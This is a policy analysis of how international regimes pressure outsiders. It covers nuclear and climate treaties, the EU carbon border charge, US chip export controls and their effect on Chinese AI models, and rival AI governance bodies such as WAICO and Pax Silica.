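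South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, then dismantled them before joining the NPT in July 1991. But it was not a major power, and the Arms Control Association notes that observers saw the disarmament as preparation for the end of apartheid. The decision came more from political change at home than from new pressure by the treaty's members.

Many of the other late accessions happened at around the same time. China entered the Montreal Protocol in 1991 and the NPT in 1992, while it was repairing its reputation, and France joined the NPT a few months after China. The end of the Cold War may therefore explain some of the apparent success of separate treaties. China's entry into the Montreal Protocol is the most convincing exception, because China demanded a specific change to the treaty and joined after getting it.

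The founders sometimes had to wait a long time. France and China joined the NPT 22 years after it took effect. France's delay did limited harm because it was already following most of the rules, but Western governments worried throughout that China was helping other countries develop nuclear weapons. Two decades would probably be too long for the founders of an AI regime to wait, because an absent power could keep building more capable models in the meantime.

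### The European carbon border charge

The European Union is testing whether trade pressure can change other countries' climate policies. Its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism entered its full phase in January 2026, after more than two years in which importers only had to report emissions. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates for the carbon dioxide released in making these goods, at a price tied to the EU's carbon market.

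If the producer has already paid a carbon price at home, the importer can deduct it from the charge. This gives foreign governments a reason to introduce their own carbon price, because they can then collect money that would otherwise go to Europe. The charge puts less pressure on outsiders than Nordhaus's uniform tariff would. Countries don't have to join anything, but those whose carbon markets are part of the EU's or linked to it, such as Norway and Switzerland, are exempt.

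Several governments acted before the full phase began. Turkey, which sells much of its steel to the EU, passed a law in July 2025 to set up a carbon market. China extended its national carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in March 2025. In May, Britain and the EU agreed to work towards linking their carbon markets, which would spare British exporters the charge. Turkey's law is the clearest response to European pressure, because China had planned to add these industries before the EU adopted the charge and Britain already had a carbon price.

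Other large countries have resisted. Russia filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization in May 2025, and India has repeatedly attacked the charge as unfair, though it is also preparing a carbon market. The United States still has no national carbon price. In an August 2025 joint trade statement, it instead got the EU to promise to work on more flexibility in how the charge applies.

So far, governments have been reacting mainly to costs they expect. Importers cannot buy certificates for their 2026 imports until February 2027. A foreign plant that only matches the EU's efficiency benchmark pays for just 2.5% of its emissions in the first year, a share that rises to 100% in 2034. Exporters may also send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, which would reduce what they pay without changing their governments' policies or the amount of carbon they emit.

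## How much have chip export controls held back China's AI?

American chip controls deny China goods that it cannot yet make in quantity, whereas the European carbon charge only makes it more expensive to sell to Europe. Like CoCom's members, the states behind the chip controls form a closed coalition against an excluded power. Four years of these controls have clearly set back China's chip industry, but their effect on its AI models is much harder to see.

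### Four years of changing rules

The United States first targeted EUV lithography machines, urging the Dutch government from 2018 to stop ASML from selling them to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. SMIC would otherwise have received its first machine in 2019, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). In October 2022, the United States restricted both advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia then designed chips that fell just below the limits, so the United States tightened the limits a year later, according to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules*.

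Japan and the Netherlands, the other two countries that make advanced chipmaking tools, followed with their own controls in 2023, though neither named China in its rules. Japan began controlling exports of 23 types of equipment in July, and the Netherlands began requiring licences for some of ASML's older machines in September.

| Date | American measure |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
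| October 2023 | Adds weaker chips, and sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad |
| December 2024 | Bans sales of high-bandwidth memory to China |
| January 2025 | Announces the diffusion rule, with licences required worldwide |
| April 2025 | Requires licences for the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market |
| May 2025 | Drops the diffusion rule |
| July 2025 | Tells Nvidia it will license H20 sales |
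| September 2025 | Extends blacklists to companies that listed firms own, then suspends this in November |
| January 2026 | Starts reviewing sales of the stronger H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | Restricts foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies |

The diffusion rule came closest to a general system for distributing AI chips. It sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands, would have faced few limits. About 120 countries in the middle tier, among them Poland, Israel and Singapore, would have faced caps on imported computing power, though companies there could have obtained more by meeting American security standards. China, Russia and other states under an American arms embargo would have stayed cut off.

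The middle tier gave outsiders a reason to accept American rules, but this incentive was never tested. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Some countries had complained that the rule shut them out of the technology, according to Malay Mail's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025).

Dropping the rule left companies in Singapore or Malaysia free to buy advanced chips without a licence and rent them to customers in China. Chinese-owned companies abroad could also rent these chips, although they still needed a licence to buy them. The US Commerce Department confirmed that licence requirement in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

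The United States also loosened its policy on direct sales. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is almost six times as powerful as the H20, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls. Terms published in the Federal Register in January 2026 capped exports of a chip to China at half the quantity sold to American users. The United States also charged a 25% tariff. By the end of May, it had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies.

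The Commerce Department closed the rental gap on 16 November 2026, during a scandal over Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore that investigators suspect of diverting chips to China. Chip suppliers now need a licence to supply any data centre abroad that will give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The department also required licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and formally repealed the diffusion rule. Chips used only to recommend videos or products are exempt. This could be a large loophole, because ByteDance, which owns TikTok, both recommends videos and develops advanced AI.

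### A coalition without a committee

Unlike CoCom's members, the states in the chip coalition have no common body. The United States writes its own rules, negotiates separately with each government whose companies matter, and constrains foreign firms directly through the foreign direct product rule and the threat of blacklisting.

The United States can therefore act quickly. Soon after the November rule, TSMC and Samsung began pausing shipments to Chinese customers such as ByteDance and Baidu, according to a Financial Times report cited in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. But the partners have no vote on whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules. The Dutch kept ASML's best machines out of China while the United States approved and taxed H200 sales there.

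The partners gained some protection from competition. AI Frontiers argues that with EUV machines and state money, SMIC would probably have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips after TSMC, and that Western firms would have expected lower profits and invested less. This protection mainly benefited chipmakers such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel, though Samsung also lost its Chinese customers for high-bandwidth memory. ASML gave up sales in China. Partner governments have complained most about demands to restrict older equipment, which the Dutch refused in their response to the MATCH Act.

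Southeast Asian countries bear costs even though they don't belong to the coalition. Companies have invested more than $30 billion in data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours, much of it to serve Chinese technology companies, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Operators that already rent to Chinese companies must get American permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Many are now looking for American customers, so the United States may gain some of the computing power that China loses.

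Malaysia has mostly complied. It began requiring permits to export AI chips when Washington threatened to restrict the country's chip supply, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. As with Sweden and Switzerland in 1951, the threat worked on a country that needed American supplies and had no substitute.

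### China's countermeasures

China can also withhold exports. In December 2024, after the United States restricted exports of memory chips and more chipmaking equipment to China, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These minerals are used in semiconductors and weapons, and China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*. In April 2025, China began controlling exports of seven rare earths, mainly in response to American tariffs.

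The sharpest clash came that autumn. In late September, the United States extended its blacklists to companies at least half owned by firms already on them, a measure called the affiliates rule. In October, China announced that its rare-earth controls would also cover foreign-made goods. Trump threatened a 100% tariff and a ban on critical software exports. At the end of the month he met President Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, and both sides backed down. China paused its October controls and the minerals ban, and the United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025).

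The truce also covered tariffs, so nobody can tell exactly how much leverage the minerals gave Beijing. Still, China, the excluded power, got the coalition's leader, the United States, to suspend one of its newest restrictions. The older chip controls stayed in place, though Trump agreed to the H200 sales just weeks later.

China called the November 2026 rental rule a breach of the two leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures. But a week later it extended its suspension of the minerals ban until 27 January 2027. Ordinary licensing and a ban on sales for American military use remain in place, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Beijing can therefore tighten supplies again without writing new rules.

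China has also restricted its own purchases of American chips. It barred state-funded data centres from using foreign AI processors, and its planning agency approves each H200 order individually, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. ByteDance and Tencent had each received only about 10,000 H200s by August. Some 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission in November, when Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

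### How short of chips is China?

The United States has about seven times as much AI computing capacity as China by Epoch AI's figures and 16 times as much by IFP's. Rented chips reduce China's disadvantage somewhat. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in April 2026 that Chinese companies had access to about an eighth of the world's AI computing power, including what they used abroad.

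China's own production of AI chips is growing, but more slowly than Nvidia's, and Nvidia's chips are more powerful. The American commerce secretary told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and Tom's Hardware puts Huawei's capacity in 2026 at about 750,000. According to Epoch AI, Huawei now produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, and this could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Only about 16% of the AI chips Huawei is making this year use Chinese-made memory, according to 80,000 Hours.

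The equipment controls are the most likely cause of this weakness. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to make advanced chips by slower and less reliable methods. Huawei avoided the problem for a while by using a shell company to order more than 2 million chips from TSMC. AI Frontiers called these chips Huawei's largest source of supply in mid-2025.

Other Chinese companies obtained finished chips illegally. Analysts measure these in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The lower end is close to what indictments and press investigations have documented, so the true figure is probably well above it. Trade records also suggest a higher figure. China recorded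 $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

IFP estimates that China has 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, with about 22% coming from smuggled chips and 24% from rented ones. By that estimate, nearly half of China's computing power comes through channels that the United States has only recently tried to close. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide a fifth of China's total computing power, but a third of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced models, because rented chips sit in larger clusters.

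The United States has devoted few people to enforcement. In 2025 it had eight export-control officers abroad, including one for all of Southeast Asia. That December, an officer went to inspect a company's Nvidia servers at a warehouse in the region and saw dummy servers bearing stickers peeled from the real ones, according to an indictment cited by Mint. The company had allegedly sent at least $510 million of servers to China. Washington plans to have 20 officers by the end of 2026.

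Nvidia has software that could show which country a chip is in, but it opposes the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make location checks compulsory. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long said there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that chips had been smuggled there, but denied that Nvidia knowingly took part (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

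### A small gap between models

China's AI models are not as far behind as they would be if computing power decided everything. On 3 December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. IFP's October estimate, based on dozens of tests, was six and a half months. Also in October, Epoch AI estimated that models with downloadable weights were six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity.

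These figures measure slightly different things. The cybersecurity gap suggests that a model can be close to the frontier on general tests but further behind on a dangerous skill. All three figures leave out unreleased models, so they may understate the lead of the best American laboratories.

Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, according to Just Security. The gap has therefore not widened much under the controls, even as American companies built far larger data centres. This is the best evidence that the controls have not held back Chinese models, but it is incomplete, because the gap might have closed without them.

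The shortage is easier to see in the services Chinese companies run for customers. DeepSeek had to limit access to its R1 model in early 2025, and in the summer of 2026 Moonshot, which makes Kimi, suspended new subscriptions because it lacked computing power, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP. According to a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed, its founder told investors in May that he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips but received 16,000.

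AI Frontiers cites media reports from 2025 that up to 80% of China's AI chips may have been idle, mostly in badly run data centres, which is some evidence against a shortage. But China could have many poorly connected chips and still lack good ones, so the idle chips don't show that DeepSeek or Moonshot had enough. The controls may also do less to hold back industrial use of AI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that as open models need less computing power to run, Chinese factories can use them widely and collect industrial data without the best chips.

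### How much of the catch-up is copying?

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies often do this legitimately, for instance to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute concerns Chinese developers who collect answers from American models in breach of the owners' terms. Anthropic says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with its Claude models in three months. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek employees of writing code to get around its access restrictions.

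IFP estimates that China would be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone, and that distillation closes roughly half the gap. IFP compares the effect of distillation to having four times as many chips. These estimates are consistent if each month of delay corresponds to the same percentage difference in computing power. A sixteenfold disadvantage then equals 13 months, and a fourfold one (the square root of 16) equals six and a half.

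But the 13-month figure depends on how much computing power Chinese laboratories have, and the top of Epoch AI's range for chip smuggling is more than five times the bottom. If the laboratories have more chips than IFP thinks, distillation accounts for less of their catch-up. There are signs that they have advanced chips. According to ChinaTalk, a study of published model weights found numerical traces of Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese companies.

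Chinese companies also have skilled researchers who have learned to do more with fewer chips. Moonshot attributes the gains in its Kimi K3 model to design changes and denies that they came from distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argued in April 2026 testimony to a House committee that distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress. Chan said the industry works on efficiency and practical uses partly because it lacks computing power and capital. Even Anthropic, which competes with these companies and wants tighter controls, says China has stayed close because of talent and loopholes in the controls as well as distillation.

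How much chip controls can achieve depends on why Chinese models have stayed close to American ones. If copying is the main reason, they will stay close until American companies learn to protect their models, however few chips reach China. If smuggled and rented chips matter more, better enforcement should widen the gap. But even a company that copies needs computing power to train on the copied answers and then to serve customers.

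### Buying time or spending leverage

Supporters of the controls say they give the United States and its allies more time. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, told The Cipher Brief that these countries can use years of slower Chinese progress to extend their lead and shape how the world governs AI. China's dependence on American-designed chips may also help the United States in a later negotiation, because Washington could offer or withhold them. IFP expected these chips to provide about 65% of China's computing power in 2027.

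The November rule strengthened this case. Tencent's president said it "sets everyone back in China." Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that, according to a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, losing all overseas computing power could stretch the time between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year. In ChinaTalk's model, each 10 percentage points of rented computing power that the rule stops delays China by a little more than a month by the end of 2028, so stopping half would gain the United States five or six months. The estimate covers access to chips, not the quality of models. It also depends heavily on enforcement, which is uncertain because Trump has since helped Huang, a vocal opponent of strict controls, return to his job at Nvidia.

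Critics think the controls reduce American leverage by pushing China to do without American chips. James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that European firms responded to American limits on satellite exports by developing their own components and advertising products free of American export rules. He adds that Turkey built a successful drone industry after the United States refused to sell it drones. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, makes a similar argument about chips, though his company wants to sell them to China.

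China is trying to become self-sufficient in chips. Its spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53% in early 2025, while overall chip investment fell slightly. Huawei now expects its next AI chip in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. The October 2022 controls may have sped up this effort but did not start it, because the Chinese government had been funding its chip industry heavily since 2014. Advanced chips are harder to replace than drones, and after seven years without EUV machines, China still cannot make the best chips in large numbers.

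China's response to the H200 supports part of each argument. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million of the chips for data centres in Southeast Asia, which shows how much they still need American hardware. Washington returned those applications without a decision. Yet when Washington approved sales to mainland China, the Chinese government let in only a small fraction of the chips. Selling more now may therefore do little to restore China's dependence on American hardware. But by 2026 Beijing had learned how suddenly the supply could stop, and it might not have turned away from American chips if the United States had never restricted them.

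Both sides could be right about different periods. The controls may slow China for several years and still leave it with a chip industry that Washington can no longer pressure. Rasser himself doubts that the United States could have kept China dependent indefinitely. If so, a coalition that wants to use chips as a bargaining tool would have to bargain while China still needs them.

### What would settle the argument

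The clearest evidence of self-sufficiency would be a leading Chinese model trained entirely on Chinese chips and released within a few months of its American rivals. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Lin, calls 2027 critical because it will show whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. Huawei's output matters relative to Nvidia's, because Huawei could double production and still fall further behind. The share of Huawei's chips that use Chinese-made memory would show how far the company still depends on stockpiles and smuggling.

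The rental rule may also show how much foreign computing power matters. Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on data centres abroad, according to Triolo, while other developers combine Nvidia chips with domestic ones. If Moonshot and Alibaba fall behind the others after February 2027, lost computing power is the likely reason. The comparison is complicated because American companies began disrupting distillation at about the same time. Chan expects the disruption to delay updates to existing models first, whereas losing computing power should delay the large training runs behind new ones. Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November 2026, is already late, but one delayed model isn't enough to tell the two causes apart.

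Export controls give the United States leverage only if China would accept something it otherwise refuses, such as foreign inspection of its data centres, in return for access to chips. A chip shortage alone does not show that it would. So far, the two governments have exchanged concessions on technology restrictions, minerals and tariffs.

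## Do the AI bodies founded so far press outsiders or serve one side?

American chip controls affect companies in countries that never agreed to them. Since 2023, governments have also created AI bodies and agreements that states choose to join. China leads one, the United States leads another, and several others belong to neither side. Such a body puts pressure on outsiders if it causes a state that stayed out to change its conduct, for example by adopting the members' rules or agreeing to negotiate, though new signatures alone don't show this.

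| Arrangement | Members or signatories | Who may join | Duties | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization (2026) | 38, including China and Russia | Any sovereign state, by its stated design | No known limits on AI | Training and a say in the organisation |
| Pax Silica (2025) | 25, led by the United States | Partners that Washington trusts | None that bind | Joint projects and investment |
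| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Mostly European states | States that helped negotiate it, others by invitation | Protect human rights when using AI | Nothing |
| Bletchley declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | States at the summit | None that bind | Nothing |
| Paris statement (2025) | About 60, without the United States or Britain | States at the summit | None that bind | Nothing |
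| Military AI declaration (2026) | 35, without the United States or China | States at the summit | None that bind | Nothing |
| UN panel and dialogue (2025) | All UN members | Automatic | None that bind | No state is outside |

### China's organisation in Shanghai

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, at an annual AI conference in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement there. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) counted ten African and twelve Asian countries among them. The other seven were Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela, according to the list in RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026).

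Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By mid-August WAICO had 38 signatories. The Business Times' *Waico* reported after the summer that no member of the G7 or the European Union had joined.

The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), but it operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). Zakon.kz's Kazakh report on the text, *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*, lists WAICO's aims as narrowing the technology gap between countries and developing common approaches to governance,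 standards and safety. The agreement covers only civilian uses, and none of these aims would stop a member from building a more powerful model.

Much of WAICO's structure was still undecided when its founders signed. In August, SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reported that the organisation had not yet settled its leadership and governance. How members will vote and who will pay matter a great deal because WAICO has one very large member and many poor ones.

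The agreement also needs governments to ratify or accept it. China was the first to do so when its legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Russia's government accepted it by decree later that month. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as the date of the decree and also as the date the agreement takes effect. The date probably applies only to the decree, because the agreement could have taken effect 20 days after China ratified it only if it needed very few ratifications.

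China proposed WAICO, hosts it and is its depositary, meaning it keeps the treaty's official records and receives notice of each acceptance. It has also promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries, according to Chinese state media. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's bid to lead AI governance would lack traction without its impressive models. Those models may also weaken the case for joining, because anyone can download many of them, so a government can get cheap Chinese AI without signing anything. Alibaba's Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*.

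WAICO has no rules yet that an outsider could copy, and it imposes no penalty for staying out. A researcher at CEIAS, a central European institute that studies Asia, described China's bid for leadership as "more aspirational than impactful" so far. WAICO may still become useful to its members, since training engineers and sharing models don't require the United States to take part.

### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Statement

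The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, lists seven founders: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Taiwan and the Netherlands were not among them, although their companies TSMC and ASML hold two of the most important chokepoints. The Pax Silica declaration had 25 signatories by August 2026. The European Commission had signed it for the whole EU in June, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

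One purpose of Pax Silica is to reduce dependence on China (Jewish Insider, *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration*, 2026). China is therefore an excluded power, and the group is in practice a closed coalition.

Signing creates no legal duty. Members get access to shared investments in AI projects, and the framework encourages joint projects and coordinated export controls, according to Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026). In June Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, announced "Pax Pass", a scheme for partners that ship valuable AI goods through Panama. It was due to start soon, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026).

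Outsiders miss these benefits, but American chip law can do a country far more harm, and membership in Pax Silica does not guarantee protection from it. The November 2026 licence rules cover Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, and Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, all founders of WAICO. For these four countries, American concern about where chips might end up evidently mattered more than which group they had joined.

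Pax Silica has attracted outsiders, gaining 18 signatories since its launch. Kazakhstan's government, for example, said joining could bring investment, technology transfer and high-tech manufacturing. There is no sign that the group has changed China's conduct. Li proposed WAICO five months before Pax Silica began, so WAICO can't have been a response to it, and China's main restrictions on minerals also came earlier.

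At Pax Silica's June summit, 35 countries and regions also signed a looser text, usually called the AI Opportunity Statement. In the version published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, the signatories express a "desire" for an approach that promotes business and innovation. They aim to champion regulation that favours growth, plan to cooperate on energy, minerals and chips, and will explore exporting AI technology together, but the text does not commit them to any of this.

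The statement fits the Trump administration's wider policy. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) says the American delegation to the February 2026 summit rejected global governance of AI in favour of what it called "real AI sovereignty". American officials still talk to allies about some harms. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported in June that they saw "potential benefits" in working with partners on some issues but opposed international bodies that would set frameworks for AI.

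### The draft letter and Kazakhstan

On 14 August 2026, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. In the draft, the department warned countries against "duplicative initiatives" and described signing the Pax Silica declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". It added, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing."

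The draft letter was undated and named neither China nor WAICO. Stanciuc writes that Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it or whether the wording would change. The State Department declined to discuss "purportedly leaked internal documents". Washington had still not sent the letter when The Next Web reported on it again later that month.

The letter would have been an odd way to enforce a commitment. Only 25 governments and other parties had signed the Pax Silica declaration, so at least ten of the 35 addressees had never made the commitment the State Department wanted them to honour. The declaration also placed no binding obligations on its signatories.

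Kazakhstan seems to have prompted the draft. It joined Pax Silica on 25 June and WAICO three weeks later, and in August it was the only country known to belong to both, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. It has large reserves of minerals that chipmakers need. The Kazakh government gave similar reasons for both decisions. It hoped Pax Silica would bring money and factories, and it wanted WAICO to help it build its AI skills and close the technology gap.

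The two groups look like separate camps, with about 60 members between them and only Kazakhstan in both. American pressure over dual membership can't be the main reason, because the membership lists barely overlapped even before the draft leaked. Most of the countries that joined WAICO are poorer and already had weaker ties to the American chip industry. Kazakhstan's case shows that a country with something both sides want can join both groups, at least while neither makes serious demands.

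Other countries balance the two powers without belonging to both groups. Malaysia helped found WAICO but, under American pressure, also introduced permits for exports of AI chips. *WAICO confronts Pax Silica* (Shkurti Özdemir, 2026), a newspaper commentary, argues that AI power comes from managing dependencies at every stage, from minerals to legal norms, rather than from choosing a side. This describes Malaysia's approach well, but Malaysia could not continue it if Washington made access to chips depend on leaving WAICO. The reported parts of the draft did not threaten this.

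WAICO's growth did stop at about the time of the leak. It gained nine members in its first month, but China's foreign ministry still put its membership at 38 on 9 November. The leak may have discouraged some governments. It's also likely that the most eager governments had hurried to sign as founders, while others were waiting to see a budget and voting rules.

The draft is the clearest case of an outsider reacting to either group. One country's entry into WAICO led American officials to consider stricter terms for their own partners. This changed American conduct but brought the United States no closer to accepting any rule on AI. The stricter terms would also have made it harder for third countries to work with both powers.

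### A map of fifteen bodies

A month before the founders signed, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compared the proposed organisation with 14 other AI bodies and texts. It used a founding document for each to score three main features. One is breadth, which runs from 0 for a narrow club to 1 for a body open to every state. Another is formality, which runs from 0 to 5, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

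The third score measures what a body emphasises. The researchers gave each theme 0, 0.5 or 1 and calculated:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

| Body or text | Orientation | Breadth | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UNESCO's AI ethics recommendation | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN panel and dialogue | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Bletchley declaration | −1.0 | 0.60 | 2 |
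| Global Partnership on AI | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Council of Europe convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Only WAICO and a Chinese declaration from 2023 were both open to all and strongly focused on sovereignty and development. Western-led bodies had narrower membership and stressed rights and safety. Guey and colleagues concluded that a second centre of AI governance was forming. They thought WAICO would most likely be a caucus where developing countries agree on positions to take to larger forums, and so less of a rival rule-maker than it first appears.

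Three themes raise the orientation score and two lower it, so a body that stressed all five equally would score +1, not 0. A body that gave safety full weight but left out rights could score +2. China's action plan of July 2025 lists safety and controllability among its principles, so WAICO's high score doesn't mean its founders ignored safety.

Guey and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They chose the two axes themselves, did not test whether independent coders would give the same scores, and covered 15 cases out of more than a hundred. They also scored WAICO on its founders' promises, when it had little more than a name, a host city and a statement of purpose. Readers may want to bear in mind that four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, though the team has published all its scores for others to check.

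WAICO's formality score is already out of date. WAICO now has a founding agreement and a list of signatories, and The Next Web reports that it has set up a secretariat. Those would earn it three points, the same as the UN panel and dialogue.

The researchers also predicted that WAICO would attract developing countries, set no political test for entry, and share few members with the Global Partnership on AI, a group founded in 2020 around democratic values and human rights. The early membership mostly supports these predictions. WAICO's founders range from democratic Brazil to Myanmar under military rule. Only three of the 38 signatories, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, also belong to the Global Partnership. Still, their decision to join both suggests that a government can profess one group's values without feeling bound to avoid the other.

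These scores describe how a body is built, and a body can be broad or formal without affecting anyone outside it. The EU AI Act has one of the lowest scores for breadth, even though European rules influence companies outside Europe. Those companies have changed their behaviour in response more than their governments have.

### Agreements without one power or both

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) is a binding treaty that requires its parties to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties have more freedom in how they deal with private companies, and the treaty exempts national security. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, so it can begin without either major power.

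The United States signed the convention in September 2024 under President Biden, but the current administration's hostility to international AI frameworks makes ratification unlikely. China took no part in the negotiations. Neither country loses anything by staying outside, and neither appears to have changed its policies because of the convention. Georgia, one of the first signatories, also signed the WAICO agreement in 2026.

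At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Britain persuaded 28 countries, including the United States and China, to recognise that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration committed them to little beyond further cooperation. It shows that the two powers can agree on a description of the danger, but it is not evidence about pressure on outsiders, because both powers took part.

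A year later, the United States launched a network of government AI safety institutes without China. In February 2025, Chinese institutions set up the China AI Safety and Development Association as their counterpart. This is perhaps the best example of an excluded power following the members' lead. But copying a type of institution required little of China, and Chinese researchers had their own reasons to want one.

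The Paris summit of February 2025 reversed the pattern. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement calling for inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused. Britain complained that the text was too vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, later recalled that Vice President J.D. Vance had used the summit to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Being in the minority did not change the American position, which the US delegation repeated in India a year later.

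Support for rules on military AI has fallen as the texts have become more specific. At The Hague in 2023, the United States and China joined some 60 countries in endorsing a general call for responsible use. In Seoul the next year, the United States endorsed a more detailed text and China did not. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration on matters such as human responsibility for weapons, clear chains of command and testing, and both the United States and China declined. Downs and others predicted this trade-off between depth and membership, which appeared even though none of the three texts was binding. Like the countries that left the landmine treaty, states probably hesitate to limit a weapon that their rivals remain free to develop.

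The United Nations avoids the problem of outsiders by including everyone. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue among governments, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. According to The Next Web, the American delegation argued there that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap, open models as a public good. The panel might eventually give governments a shared account of the risks. The dialogue cannot require either power to do anything, and neither appeared to persuade the other at the first meeting.

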